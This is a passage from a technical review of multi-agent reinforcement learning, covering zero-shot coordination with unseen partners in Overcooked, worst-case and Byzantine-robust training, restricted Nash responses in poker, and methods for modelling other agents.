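Changing the random seed does not guarantee a different style of play. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, therefore paid the partners to differ. Each partner's reward at step $t$ becomes

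$$r_t-\alpha\log\bar{\pi}(a_t\mid s_t),\qquad \bar{\pi}(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a\mid s)$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average policy of the population and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. An action that the population rarely takes in a given state earns more. Averaged over actions, the bonus is proportional to the entropy of $\bar{\pi}$, which is highest when the population as a whole uses every action equally.

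That can happen because the partners have different habits or because each one acts at random, and the entropy does not distinguish the two. In the long-counter kitchen, the largest bonuses raised the entropy to 1.791, almost exactly the maximum for six actions ($\ln 6\approx1.792$). Five partners that each always chose a different action would reach only $\ln 5\approx1.609$, so some of the entropy must have come from partners acting at random.

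Zhao and colleagues also changed the second stage. An agent that meets all partners equally often can raise its average by excelling with the easy ones, so they paired the agent more often with partners it scored poorly with. This moves the method partway towards preparing for the worst partner. The resulting agent scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play in all five kitchens when paired with a model of human play, although its training population was half the size. Removing either the bonus or the extra practice with difficult partners lowered its score. With real people, it scored about as high on average as two people playing together.

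### Gaps in the population

A large population can still lack an important kind of partner. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) used language models to describe distinct ways of playing a game, such as specialising in carrying onions to the pot, and to turn each description into a program. They trained an ego agent with these programs as partners, then tested it with hand-scripted partners that the language models had never seen.

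In Overcooked, Fictitious Co-Play agents scored zero with their worst test partner. Their training partners had mostly fetched the onions, so the agents rarely had to, and they never put an onion in a pot during the tests. The agent trained with the programs averaged 31.2 with its worst partner, compared with 11.2 for the best competing method. But the standard deviation across five runs was 44.6, so the method was unreliable.

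This agent switched roles to suit its partner. When the partner fetched onions, the agent fetched a dish and served the soup, and when the partner took the dish, the agent fetched onions. It had not been given a goal model, and it may not have needed much memory either, since a cook can often tell what its partner is doing from what the partner is carrying.

Teiletche and colleagues also varied the number of distinct behaviours in the pool. With one or two, every ego agent failed almost completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the average worst-case reward rose sharply, to 39 at best. But Overcooked has only a few jobs, and Strouse and colleagues warned that more complex games might need unrealistically large populations.

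Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, tried to make such populations practical to train. The partners share most of one network, and each has a small separate part that chooses its actions. In a game where each of two players picks one of 50 options, when the population had only two members, every method tested did much worse in cross-play than in self-play. Their method's cross-play score improved markedly as the population grew.

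Unlike people, frozen partners also never adjust to the ego agent. *NestRL* (2026) addresses this by training agents for partners that adapt to them.

### Varying the kitchen as well

An agent trained with a well-chosen population of partners may still learn to cooperate in only one environment. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) therefore varied the kitchen instead of the partner. They trained agents in self-play on layouts from a generator that can produce up to $1.16\times10^{17}$ of them.

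In cross-play on five standard kitchens, these agents scored higher on average than Fictitious Co-Play agents, although only the latter had trained in those kitchens. On 100 new layouts, the Fictitious Co-Play agents scored zero. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent trained in one kitchen learns sequences of moves, such as walking to the third square from the left, rather than how to make soup with someone. Their result complicates the case for varied partners, because self-play was enough to improve play with strangers. It also fits the earlier finding by Gessler and colleagues that much of the failure in cross-play comes from unfamiliar situations.

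In a study with 80 people, the agent trained on many kitchens scored lower than the best single-kitchen agent, which had learned to predict its partner's actions. But people rated the many-kitchen agent as more adaptive and less frustrating, and it collided with them less often.

The most recent work, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), combines varied partners with varied environments. It first shows why varying the kitchens alone might not be enough, using a foraging game in which two agents earn a reward only when both stand on the same one of two goal squares. Agents trained in self-play across many layouts coped with new goal positions but did worse with a new partner. When the goal positions and the partner were both new, they earned about half as much as agents trained with the combined method.

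For Overcooked, Zhang and colleagues trained six partners in self-play across generated kitchens and kept early, middle and late copies of each. They then trained the ego agent with this frozen pool, again across generated kitchens. The ego agent also had to predict the next state of the game from its memory and its own action. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the error in these predictions, training maximises

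$$\mathbb{E}_{m,\rho}\left[J_m(\pi,\rho)\right]-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$$

where $m$ is a kitchen, $\rho$ is a partner and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prediction error. The next state depends partly on what the partner does, so accurate prediction requires some knowledge of the partner.

The agent had a higher average cross-play score than every rival on the five standard kitchens, even though most of its rivals had trained in those kitchens and it never had. It also did best on 100 new layouts. In the human study, 73 people each played one game with each of six agents in one of two kitchens. The agent earned the highest average return, and people rated it the most adaptive and least frustrating.

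This is strong evidence that an agent can work well with strangers without an explicit goal model, but weaker evidence that reward alone is enough. The agent's cross-play score was clearly lower without the prediction task. Zhang and colleagues also report that Jha's team had tried combining varied partners and kitchens with standard networks, without good results. The comparison with Jha's method changes both the partners and the training objective, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the partner pool.

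The partners in the new pool were also not unusually varied. The pool scored 0.299 across the standard kitchens on a measure of how differently its members acted in the same state, compared with 0.309 for the Fictitious Co-Play pool and 0.429 for the most varied rival pool.

### What the agent's memory contains

Mon-Williams and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether reward teaches an agent about its partner. Their partners could do two jobs, putting ingredients in the pot and serving soup, and differed in how long they had to wait between actions at each job. The waits were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps in training and 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 in testing, and every test partner was new to the ego agent. The ego agent had an extra action that told its partner which job to do.

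Across five small kitchens, this agent made more soup than either a network without memory or a recurrent network trained with only one partner. It was also better at matching partners to the job they did faster. At the start of an episode, linear probes (classifiers that predict a partner's speed from the agent's memory) did no better than a baseline trained on random data. They became more accurate as the agent spent time with its partner.

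The probes recovered much less about partner speed from the memory of an agent that met the same range of partners but could not assign their jobs. The argument from reward predicts this difference, because an agent that assigns jobs needs to know which one its partner does faster. Partner speed makes less difference to what an agent should do when it can't assign jobs, so training is less likely to preserve the information. For a similar reason, when Mon-Williams and colleagues made the ego agent faster, it tended to learn a policy that ignored its partner's abilities.

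One complication is that the probes recovered more from the agent trained with a single partner than from the one that met many partners but could not direct them. The single-partner agent had never needed to tell partners apart, so some of what the probes found was probably a trace of recent events, such as how quickly ingredients had reached the pot. Successful probing does not prove that an agent uses the information.

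The agent's behaviour after a change of partner is more convincing. The researchers trained it on 600-step episodes in which the partner had a 50% chance of changing once, at an unpredictable moment. In the tests, they switched partners exactly halfway through, from one that was fast at preparing ingredients to one that was fast at serving. Soup production recovered in all three kitchens, and the agent moved the new partner mostly to serving. However, the agent had been trained on such changes, so the test does not show how it would handle a kind of change it had not been trained on.

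In both experiments, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained each kind of agent five times per kitchen and kept the run with the highest return. The results therefore show what this training can achieve but not how often it succeeds.

They also trained "blind" agents, which could not see their partners and knew only their own position, the direction they faced and what they were holding. Their partners' skill at preparing ingredients ranged from flawless to completely random. With new partners, blind agents that had trained with a range of partners averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for those without memory.

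The most informative comparison is between 9.43 and 5.8, because a blind cook without memory cannot keep track of how many onions it has put in the pot and would struggle with any partner. The gain from varied partners suggests that an agent can learn about a partner from the consequences of its actions, for instance by finding that a pot it expected to be full is not. The agent could also have learned a more cautious routine that works with everyone.

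All of these agents learned about their partners' ability, not their goals. In the speed experiments, the agents had no goal to infer because they chose their partner's job themselves. The later study by Zhang and colleagues has a similar limit. The researchers could tell from their agent's memory whether its partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, and the agent acted differently depending on the stage. In one situation, it put the last onion in a nearly full pot with a novice partner, but added the onion to a nearer, less full pot with a skilled one. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a representation of broad skill, not of what a particular partner intends to do.

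An agent trained with varied partners may also find it hard to reuse what it learned on a new task. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) argues that such training produces an adaptable policy but no separate model of a partner's abilities that the agent could carry over.

### Opponents that exploit adaptation

When interests conflict, an agent that adapts to others also gives them a way to influence it. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues studied this in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma (*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, 2026). Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

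The learning agents were sequence models, which process the whole history of a game. Each played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed opponents. A fixed opponent's probability of cooperating depended only on the previous round, and the researchers drew these probabilities at random. The learning agents had to work out from the play whom they were facing. They learned to cooperate with each other, whereas independent learners in this game often end up betraying each other.

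To find out why, Weis and colleagues first trained an agent against only the fixed opponents. It learned to identify an opponent's strategy and switch to a best response within a single game, without changing its weights. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned *extortion*, which means making cooperation the other player's best option while keeping most of the gains.

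As an invented example, suppose the extorter betrays whenever its opponent betrayed in the last round, and cooperates 60% of the time when its opponent cooperated. An opponent that always cooperates earns an average of 0.2 per round, while the extorter earns 1.4. An opponent that always betrays will soon earn nothing. An opponent looking for its best response will therefore cooperate, even though the extorter earns more.

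Finally, the researchers paired two extorters. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, first within games and then through training, until both cooperated. This step was less stable with a standard learning algorithm, and some pairs returned to mutual betrayal. The explanation builds on *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), which found the same progression in pools that mixed ordinary learners with agents designed to account for others' learning. Weis and colleagues did not need to separate the two kinds of agent, because their agents adapted within each game and also learned across games.

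Cooperation also failed when the researchers removed the fixed opponents, or when they told the agents whom they were facing, by giving them either a fixed opponent's exact strategy or a signal that the opponent was another learner. Agents given this information no longer had to infer anything from play, and they learned to betray. This complicates goal modelling. A true-goal agent shows the most that inference could gain against an opponent with a fixed policy, but when both sides are learning, giving an agent more information can change what its opponent learns and leave both worse off.

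The agents that cooperated in these experiments had trained together, so their cooperation does not show that they would cooperate with unfamiliar agents. The frozen agent is the clearer test of robustness. It had trained against a very wide range of fixed opponents and could respond well to them, but an opponent trained specifically against it could still exploit its tendency to adapt.

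## The case for preparing for the worst partner

A goal model and a memory trained on varied partners both prepare the ego agent for behaviour its designers foresaw, either by listing possible goals or by choosing the training population. Worst-case training addresses the possibility that the designers foresaw the wrong behaviour. On this view, a policy that relies on a model of another agent is robust only if it still does tolerably well when the model's predictions are wrong.

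In rock-paper-scissors, acting on a wrong belief about the opponent can lose much more than acting on a correct one gains. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the ego agent believes that its opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. The best response is paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter of them, for an average of 0.25 a round. If the opponent always plays scissors instead, paper loses 1 a round. Picking all three moves with equal probability earns an average of 0 against either opponent. If these are the only two possibilities, paper is the better choice only when the ego agent is more than 80% sure of its belief.

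The ego agent could correct its belief by watching its opponent. This works well in a long game against an opponent with fixed habits. It works less well if one early mistake causes a large loss, or if the opponent plays predictably only until the ego agent relies on the pattern.

### Minimax training

The most direct way to prepare is to train for the partner that does the most damage, by solving

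$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\rho}J(\pi,\rho)$$

where $\rho$ ranges over the policies the other agent might follow. This *minimax* idea entered multiagent reinforcement learning in 1994, with an algorithm for small games called minimax Q-learning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, adapted it to deep networks and continuous actions, such as pushing in any direction with any force.

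Their method, M3DDPG, extends a standard algorithm called MADDPG. In MADDPG, each agent has a *critic* during training, a network that estimates the agent's future return from the actions of everyone in the game. M3DDPG changes what the critic estimates. If $a$ is the ego agent's action and $b$ stands for the actions of all the others, the new critic aims to satisfy

$$Q(s,a,b)=r(s,a,b)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\min_{b'}Q(s',\pi(s'),b')\right]$$

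The value of a move is its immediate reward plus the return the ego agent can expect if all other agents act as harmfully as possible from the next step on.

With continuous actions there are infinitely many $b'$ to search, and training would have to repeat the search at every update. Li and colleagues replaced it with a single nudge. They start from the actions the others would have taken anyway and shift them a short distance in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate fastest:

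$$\hat b=b-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_b Q}{\lVert\nabla_b Q\rVert}$$

The size of the nudge is $\alpha$, and $\alpha=0$ gives ordinary MADDPG. The nudge requires only one extra gradient calculation, and limiting its size means the agent can still learn. The worst possible cook would stand in the only doorway for the whole episode, so every policy would score zero with it and an agent trained with it would learn nothing.

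Li and colleagues tested M3DDPG in four games in a simple two-dimensional world, each with a team and a lone adversary. In one, three slow chasers pursue a faster runner. In another, two agents must reach one of two landmarks without revealing to the adversary which one is their target. In all four games, teams scored highest when M3DDPG had trained them and MADDPG had trained the adversary, and lowest when the methods were swapped. M3DDPG teams also performed better against new adversaries trained purely to disrupt them.

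The weakness is that the nudge covers only behaviour close to what the training partners already do. Li and colleagues warn that their agents may still do badly against opponents with drastically different strategies, and an unseen partner may well use such a strategy.

Minimax training can also be too pessimistic. An agent that expects harm from everyone has little reason to rely on a teammate, so it can miss the gains from cooperation, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. In games with mixed interests, M3DDPG in principle needs to nudge only the opponents' actions, but Li and colleagues found that also nudging teammates' actions, by a smaller amount, could improve the policy further.

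### Reacting less to others

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) proposes a method, MIR3, that needs no adversary during training. It penalises agents for letting their actions depend too much on what they have observed. At each step, the reward becomes

$$r_t-\lambda\,I(h_t;a_t),\qquad I(h;a)=\mathbb{E}_{h}\left[\sum_a\pi(a\mid h)\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{p(a)}\right]$$

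where $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions, $p(a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$ overall, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The quantity $I$ is the *mutual information* between history and action. It is zero if the agent behaves the same way whatever it has seen.

If the partner in the two-pot kitchen chooses each pot half the time, an ego agent that always follows its partner has mutual information of $\ln 2\approx0.69$ at that decision, while one that always goes to pot A has none. Following the partner is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than $0.69\lambda$. A goal model, by contrast, is meant to make the ego agent's action depend more on what its partner is doing.

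Less dependence between agents is useful because one agent's failure can spread. If a broken robot wanders off, its teammates adjust, and soon several robots are in the wrong place. Preparing for every failure separately takes a lot of computation, since a team of ten where any agent might fail has 1,023 possible combinations of failed agents. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the penalised reward is a lower bound on an objective that combines normal performance with average worst-case performance across all these combinations. Agents can raise that bound by training only with teammates that work properly. The bound may be loose, however, so experiments are needed to measure how much protection the penalty gives.

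The researchers used six battles from the video game StarCraft II, in which each agent controls one unit of a team. During testing, an adversary took over one unit and played to make the team lose. The team couldn't win with one unit lost, so the researchers gave it extra units. MIR3 was more robust than every rival method, including M3DDPG and a method that trains against each possible failure, and it did not reduce performance when there was no attack. The rivals' agents either followed the hostile unit out of position or held their ground but stopped concentrating fire on one enemy at a time. MIR3 agents avoided both mistakes.

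In the second task, ten small wheeled robots had to gather in one place. The researchers trained the policies in simulation and transferred them directly to real robots in an arena two metres square. MIR3 earned 14.29% more reward than the best rival on the real robots, while ordinary MADDPG failed to bring the group together. The penalty added about 3% to MADDPG's training time in this task, whereas M3DDPG took more than three times as long as MADDPG.

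In one StarCraft battle, penalty weights $\lambda$ up to 0.0005 improved robustness and slightly improved ordinary teamwork. At higher weights, both collapsed, because the penalty covers everything in the agent's history, including the positions of its enemies. The paper also acknowledges that training against explicit adversaries may work better when only a few kinds of failure are possible.

Both tasks suit this approach because every properly functioning teammate has the same known goal, so an agent loses little by ignoring clues about its teammates' goals. In the coin game, however, a partner's secret colour determines which coins are worth collecting. The same penalty would discourage the ego agent from using clues about that colour, which is the information it most needs.

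### Beliefs about who is faulty

Worst-case training can also include a model of other agents. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies *Byzantine failures*, in which any member of a team may malfunction or fall under hostile control and the others do not know which. In its game, each agent has a hidden *type* for the whole episode. A type 0 agent follows the team's policy, while an adversary chooses the actions of a type 1 agent. In these terms, M3DDPG amounts to assuming that every other agent is type 1.

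The ego agent keeps a belief $P(\theta\mid h)$ about the types $\theta$ of all agents, given its history $h$, and chooses its policy to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{\theta}P(\theta\mid h)\,\min_{\rho}V_{\theta}(\pi,\rho)$$

where $V_\theta(\pi,\rho)$ is the team's expected return if the types are $\theta$ and any faulty agent follows $\rho$. The agent is still pessimistic about what a faulty teammate will do, but it no longer assumes that a given teammate is faulty. Earlier methods in effect used the prior $P(\theta)$, so they settled on a single compromise between trust and caution.

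Suppose one teammate in ten is faulty. Relying on a teammate earns a reward of 10 if it is sound and −20 if it is faulty, while working alone always earns 4. An agent that uses only the prior relies on every teammate, earning 7 on average, but gets −20 whenever the teammate is faulty. An agent that updates its belief should stop relying on a teammate once the probability of a fault passes 0.2. If the teammate takes a single action that is five times as likely from a faulty teammate as from a sound one, that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.36, and the agent should work alone.

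Li, Guo and colleagues prove that as the history grows without limit, the belief converges to the true types and the policy does at least as well as one based on the prior. But real episodes are finite, and an adversary can do damage before the belief converges. The agents also cannot apply Bayes' rule exactly because they do not know the adversary's policy, so they estimate the types with a network trained on labelled examples.

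Li, Guo and colleagues tested the method in a simple matrix game, a foraging game and a StarCraft battle, with adversaries trained against the finished team. The method came close to the highest reward possible under attack in all three games and matched a comparison agent that was told the true types. It also coped with disturbances it had not trained on, including teammates acting at random and noise in an agent's observations. The researchers report that its rewards, averaged over all the disturbances, were 5.81%, 5.88% and 25.45% higher than those of the rival methods in the three games.

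A version without the belief made mistakes. In one StarCraft battle, two damaged units retreated when the hostile unit advanced, apparently because they took it for an ally coming to help. Their retreat exposed a third unit, which the enemy destroyed.

### Adversaries with many possible goals

Allowing a teammate's type to be only sound or as harmful as possible leaves out most of the ways the teammate could go wrong. A robot with a jammed wheel is not trying to ruin the mission, and a hijacked one may only be trying to steal the cargo. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, argue that a policy trained for the worst case can be far from optimal with such agents. They add that a single adversary produced by gradient descent may not be the worst one, and that agents can overfit to it.

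In their game, an agent's type is a number between 0 and 1 that represents its reward function. An agent of type 0 aims for the team to succeed, an agent of type 1 aims for it to fail, and each type in between has a different aim. Types are therefore a continuum of goals in this report's sense. They seek a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which every agent's policy is optimal given its beliefs and agents update those beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever possible. For the team, this equilibrium minimises *Bayesian regret*, the shortfall from the best response, averaged over the prior on adversaries.

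No team can train against infinitely many adversaries, so Kazari and Dán group them by how much damage they do. They first train an ordinary cooperative policy $\pi_0$ as a reference. If $V_{\max}$ is the return it earns with no adversary, $V_{\min}$ the lowest return an adversary can force on it, and $V(\pi_0,\rho)$ its return with adversary $\rho$, the *severity* of $\rho$ is

$$\eta_\rho=\frac{V_{\max}-V(\pi_0,\rho)}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}$$

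Suppose the team earns 100 undisturbed and 20 at worst. An adversary that brings it down to 60 has a severity of 0.5. If severity is divided into four equal bands, this is the top of the second band. The method, BATPAL, trains one adversary per band to do the most harm it can within its band. It also trains the team against all of them at the same time, with a belief about which agent is compromised and how severely.

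Kazari and Dán also prove that if the team follows the best worst-case policy for band $k$ of $K$, its regret against any adversary in that band is at most $k/K$ of the range from $V_{\min}$ to $V_{\max}$. In the example, this limit is 40 for the second band, compared with 80 for a single band covering all adversaries. They assume that agents can see the whole state and that the team is already using the right policy for the band, so the limit does not cover the time the team needs to work out which band it faces.

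The table shows win rates in a StarCraft battle with five agents. Neither adversary was in BATPAL's training set. One minimises the team's reward, and the other does somewhat less damage so that its behaviour looks more normal.

| Team | No attack | Minimises team reward | Also tries to look normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATPAL | 98% | 72% | 52% |
| BATPAL without the belief | 96% | 33% | 30% |
| BATPAL told the adversary's true type | 100% | 34% | 42% |
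| Method of Li, Guo and colleagues | 96% | 35% | 27% |
| Ordinary cooperative training | 96% | 0% | 10% |
| Trained against that adversary and told its type | 100% | 75% | 83% |

BATPAL did better than the other robust methods against most attacks in all four environments that Kazari and Dán tested. But in this battle, a rival scored 84% to BATPAL's 66% against the mildest adversary. The method of Li, Guo and colleagues scored low here, although its results were near-perfect in their own tests, where the StarCraft team had a spare unit.

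Surprisingly, telling the team the adversary's true type removed most of the benefit. Kazari and Dán attribute this to the type describing how severe an attack is, not what kind it is. An adversary that hoards onions and one that blocks the pot might reduce a kitchen's output by the same number of soups, and so fall in the same severity band, but they call for different responses. A belief estimated from behaviour may include some of the missing detail. In a simpler game with three agents, knowing the true type helped against one of three unseen attacks and hurt against the other two. Although the theory is about goals, the implemented agent models damage, and the experiment did not test whether modelling the adversary's actual goal would do better.

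### Exploiting a model while limiting the loss

An agent with a model of its opponent also needs to decide how far to rely on that model. In rock-paper-scissors, the simplest compromise, though not the best, is to play paper a third of the time and choose at random in the other rounds. The ego agent then earns 0.083 if its belief is right and loses 0.33 against scissors. Both amounts are a third of what it would gain or lose by always playing paper.

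| Policy | If the belief is right | Against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |
| All moves equally | 0 | 0 |
| Paper in 1/3 of rounds, otherwise random | 0.083 | −0.33 |
| Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.167 | −0.33 |

The last policy earns twice as much as the simple compromise for the same risk. Rock breaks even against the believed opponent and beats scissors, the move that beats paper. Random play sometimes plays scissors, which loses 0.25 a round to the believed opponent. The ego agent can therefore keep two-thirds of the possible gain while accepting one-third of the possible loss.

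Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced a general way to find such policies, called the *restricted Nash response*. They imagine an opponent that must follow the model $\hat\rho$ with probability $p$ and is otherwise free to do anything. The ego agent solves

$$\max_{\pi}\left[p\,J(\pi,\hat\rho)+(1-p)\min_{\rho}J(\pi,\rho)\right]$$

At $p=0$ this is minimax play, and at $p=1$ it is the best response to the model. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the agent plays all moves equally when $p$ is below 2/3, the mixture of paper and rock when $p$ is between 2/3 and 8/9, and only paper when $p$ is above 8/9.

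Johanson and colleagues prove that, for any $p$ above zero, no policy with the same or a smaller worst-case loss earns more against the model than the solution does. Such a policy would earn more when the opponent follows the model and at least as much when the opponent is free, so it would have a higher total than the solution, which is impossible because the solution maximizes that total.

They tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em against other poker programs. One of these, A60, was very weak. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, so a player who folds every hand scores -750.

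| Policy | Against A60 | Average over eight opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to a model of A60 | 2170 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | 78 |
| Approximate equilibrium | 93 | 56 |

The best response beat A60 by a huge margin but lost to all seven other programs. The restricted Nash response beat A60 by just over a quarter as much, but its average result was better than even the equilibrium player's. It also still did well when the model was slightly wrong. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, were nearly identical. A best response to S1399 won 118 against S1399 but only 75 against S1239, while a restricted Nash response won 112 against S1399 and 105 against S1239.

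When Johanson and colleagues varied $p$, they found, as in rock-paper-scissors, that giving up a small amount of winnings against the model greatly reduced the worst-case loss. They then built players that switched between four counter-strategies according to how well each was doing. Against two programs from outside the training set, the player with restricted Nash responses did better than the approximate equilibrium, and the player with best responses did poorly. However, these models describe strategies, and a goal model would have been no use here because every poker player has the same known goal of winning chips.

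A restricted Nash response fixes the level of trust before play begins, whereas *Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain about the Opponents* (Fu, Tian and colleagues, 2022) adjusts it during play according to results. The agent first learns to represent opponents' policies as points in a continuous space, and trains one policy that takes such a point as an input. When it meets an opponent, it keeps a probability distribution over where that opponent lies in the space, and the trained policy acts greedily to exploit the current estimate. An *adversarial bandit* algorithm chooses between this greedy policy and a fixed conservative one, favouring whichever has produced higher rewards so far without assuming that it will continue to do so.

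Fu and colleagues prove that their agent has a better regret guarantee than it would have by always using either policy. The agent outperformed earlier methods in a small poker game and a predator-prey game, against opponents that included unseen and adaptive ones. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) later proved a stronger result for repeated zero-sum games in which neither side has an advantage. If the safe strategy uses every available action, as it does in rock-paper-scissors, an agent can cap its total expected loss at a fixed amount however long the game lasts, while its winnings from an exploitable opponent grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

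These guarantees depend on a safe fallback policy. In poker, equilibrium play provides one against any opponent. In a kitchen, the nearest equivalent is a routine for making soup alone, which the ego agent can switch to when its model of the partner fails, provided the partner does not block its path. If a counter divides the kitchen so that neither cook can finish a dish without the other, there is no such routine, and a partner that refuses to help can keep the score at zero whatever policy the ego agent uses.

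## Does it matter whether the model predicts goals, actions or rewards?

The argument for goal models assumes that a goal is the most useful thing to predict about another agent. Researchers have also trained networks to predict the other agent's actions, its observations, the state of the game a few steps later, or the reward the ego agent is about to earn. These targets have a practical advantage because the record of each game contains the right answers, whereas it contains goals only if a designer has listed the possible goals and labelled them. In the largest comparison so far, no single target worked best in every game, but the comparison did not include a model that estimates goals from a list.

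### What each method predicts

Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called LIAM. A recurrent network, the *encoder*, reads the ego agent's own observations and past actions and compresses them into a short list of numbers $z_t$, called an *embedding*. A second network, the *decoder*, uses the embedding to reconstruct the other agent's current observation $o'_t$ and action $a'_t$. Training minimises

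$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\lVert \hat o(z_t)-o'_t\rVert^2-\log \hat p(a'_t\mid z_t)\right]$$

where $\hat o$ and $\hat p$ are the decoder's two outputs. The first term penalises errors about what the other agent sees, and the second penalises giving a low probability to the action it took. The policy receives $z_t$ along with the ego agent's own observation. After training, the designers discard the decoder, so the ego agent needs no access to the other agent's data during play.

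In one game used to test LIAM, two partners must each go to the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour. The ego agent sends messages and watches how its partner reacts. After ten steps, LIAM identified the ego agent's own colour more than 90% of the time. The most useful fact about the partner in this game is the colour it sees, which neither its goal nor its next action would fully capture.

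*Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) models the other agent's whole policy. Its method, MeLIBA, learns to predict all of the other agent's remaining actions in the episode. It divides its embedding into a fixed "character" and a "mental state" that can change at every step, and gives the policy both estimates along with their uncertainty. The paper tests MeLIBA in a repeated game of chicken against three opponents, which swerve only after the ego agent has swerved once, twice or three times in a row, respectively. The character variable distinguished the three opponents within one or two rounds, and the mental state learned to track the number of swerves.

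Yu, Jiang and Lu (2024), in *Opponent Modeling based on Subgoal Inference*, argue that predicting the next action is shortsighted, since many routes lead to the same destination. They also expect different opponents to pass through many of the same states. Their method, OMG, therefore predicts a future state, which they call a subgoal. During training, it looks back over a finished episode and picks one of the $H$ states that followed each step:

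$$\bar g_t=\arg\max_{s'\in\{s_{t+1},\dots,s_{t+H}\}}V(s_t,s')$$

Here $V$ is the return the ego agent expects from the current state if $s'$ is the subgoal. In games with conflicting interests, the method takes the minimum instead.

This rule selects the upcoming state that is best or worst for the ego agent, regardless of what the opponent wants. OMG's subgoals are therefore forecasts of upcoming states, which may not match the opponent's goals. An animal fleeing a predator, for example, may run into a corner without wanting to be there. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) describes a method that does estimate goals. It applies the same Bayesian update as inverse planning and uses earlier episodes to set the starting probabilities.

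The fourth target comes from Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues, who train an embedding to predict the ego agent's own reward over the next few steps. Suppose $R_t$ is the reward that followed step $t$, and $R_j$ ranges over the rewards that followed each step in a batch of examples. Training minimises

$$-\log\frac{\exp\left(u_t\cdot v(R_t)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left(u_t\cdot v(R_j)/\tau\right)}$$

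where $u_t$ is computed from the embedding, $v$ turns a reward into a vector of the same length, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The network thus learns to pick out the reward that really followed. Details about the opponent that make no difference to the ego agent's reward can drop out of the embedding. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues also prove that the more information the embedding carries about upcoming rewards, the lower an upper bound on the ego agent's uncertainty about its return.

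The methods need different data. In *Contrastive Learning-Based Agent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Chang and colleagues (2024) point out that designers often can't record what a partner observes, especially if the partner is a person. Their method, CLAM, uses only the ego agent's observations. It learns to recognise when two stretches of play come from the same episode, so it tends to represent whatever stays constant throughout an episode, such as the partner's policy.

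| Method | What it learns to predict | Data about the other agent in training | Data about the other agent during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIAM | Current observation and action | Observations and actions | None |
| MeLIBA | All remaining actions | Actions, with the full state visible | The same |
| OMG | A state in the next few steps | Actions, with the full state visible | The same |
| Future reward | The ego agent's own reward | None | None |
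| CLAM | Which stretches of play belong together | None | None |

### A comparison across four games

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues suspected that the best target depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent's next move is all that matters, whereas a chess player also needs to anticipate later positions. They built an agent, MIX, with four recurrent encoders that predict the opponent's action, the opponent's observation, a future state and the ego agent's future reward. Each encoder sees only the ego agent's own observations and previous action. A further network combines their outputs $e_1,\dots,e_4$ into one embedding,

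$$z=\sum_{k=1}^{4}w_k\odot e_k$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the four weights for each entry add up to 1. The weights depend on the current situation and learn from the ego agent's reward, while each encoder learns only from its own prediction errors.

The researchers compared MIX with LIAM, MeLIBA, OMG and an agent with no model of its opponents. All five learned their policies with the same standard algorithm. The researchers did not test Self Other-Modeling or similar methods, which they criticise for needing a fixed list of goals.

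The first game was Kuhn poker, which has two players and three cards. Each episode lasted 33 to 50 hands, so the ego agent had time to learn how its opponent played. The opponents followed simple rules and differed in how often they bet in two situations. In predator-prey, the ego agent was the prey and could see only nearby predators. It earned a point for touching exactly one of the three predators and lost a point for touching several. In level-based foraging, two agents collected food on a 9-by-9 grid, and some items required both of them. In the football task, the ego agent had to score against a goalkeeper and five defenders controlled by the game's built-in program.

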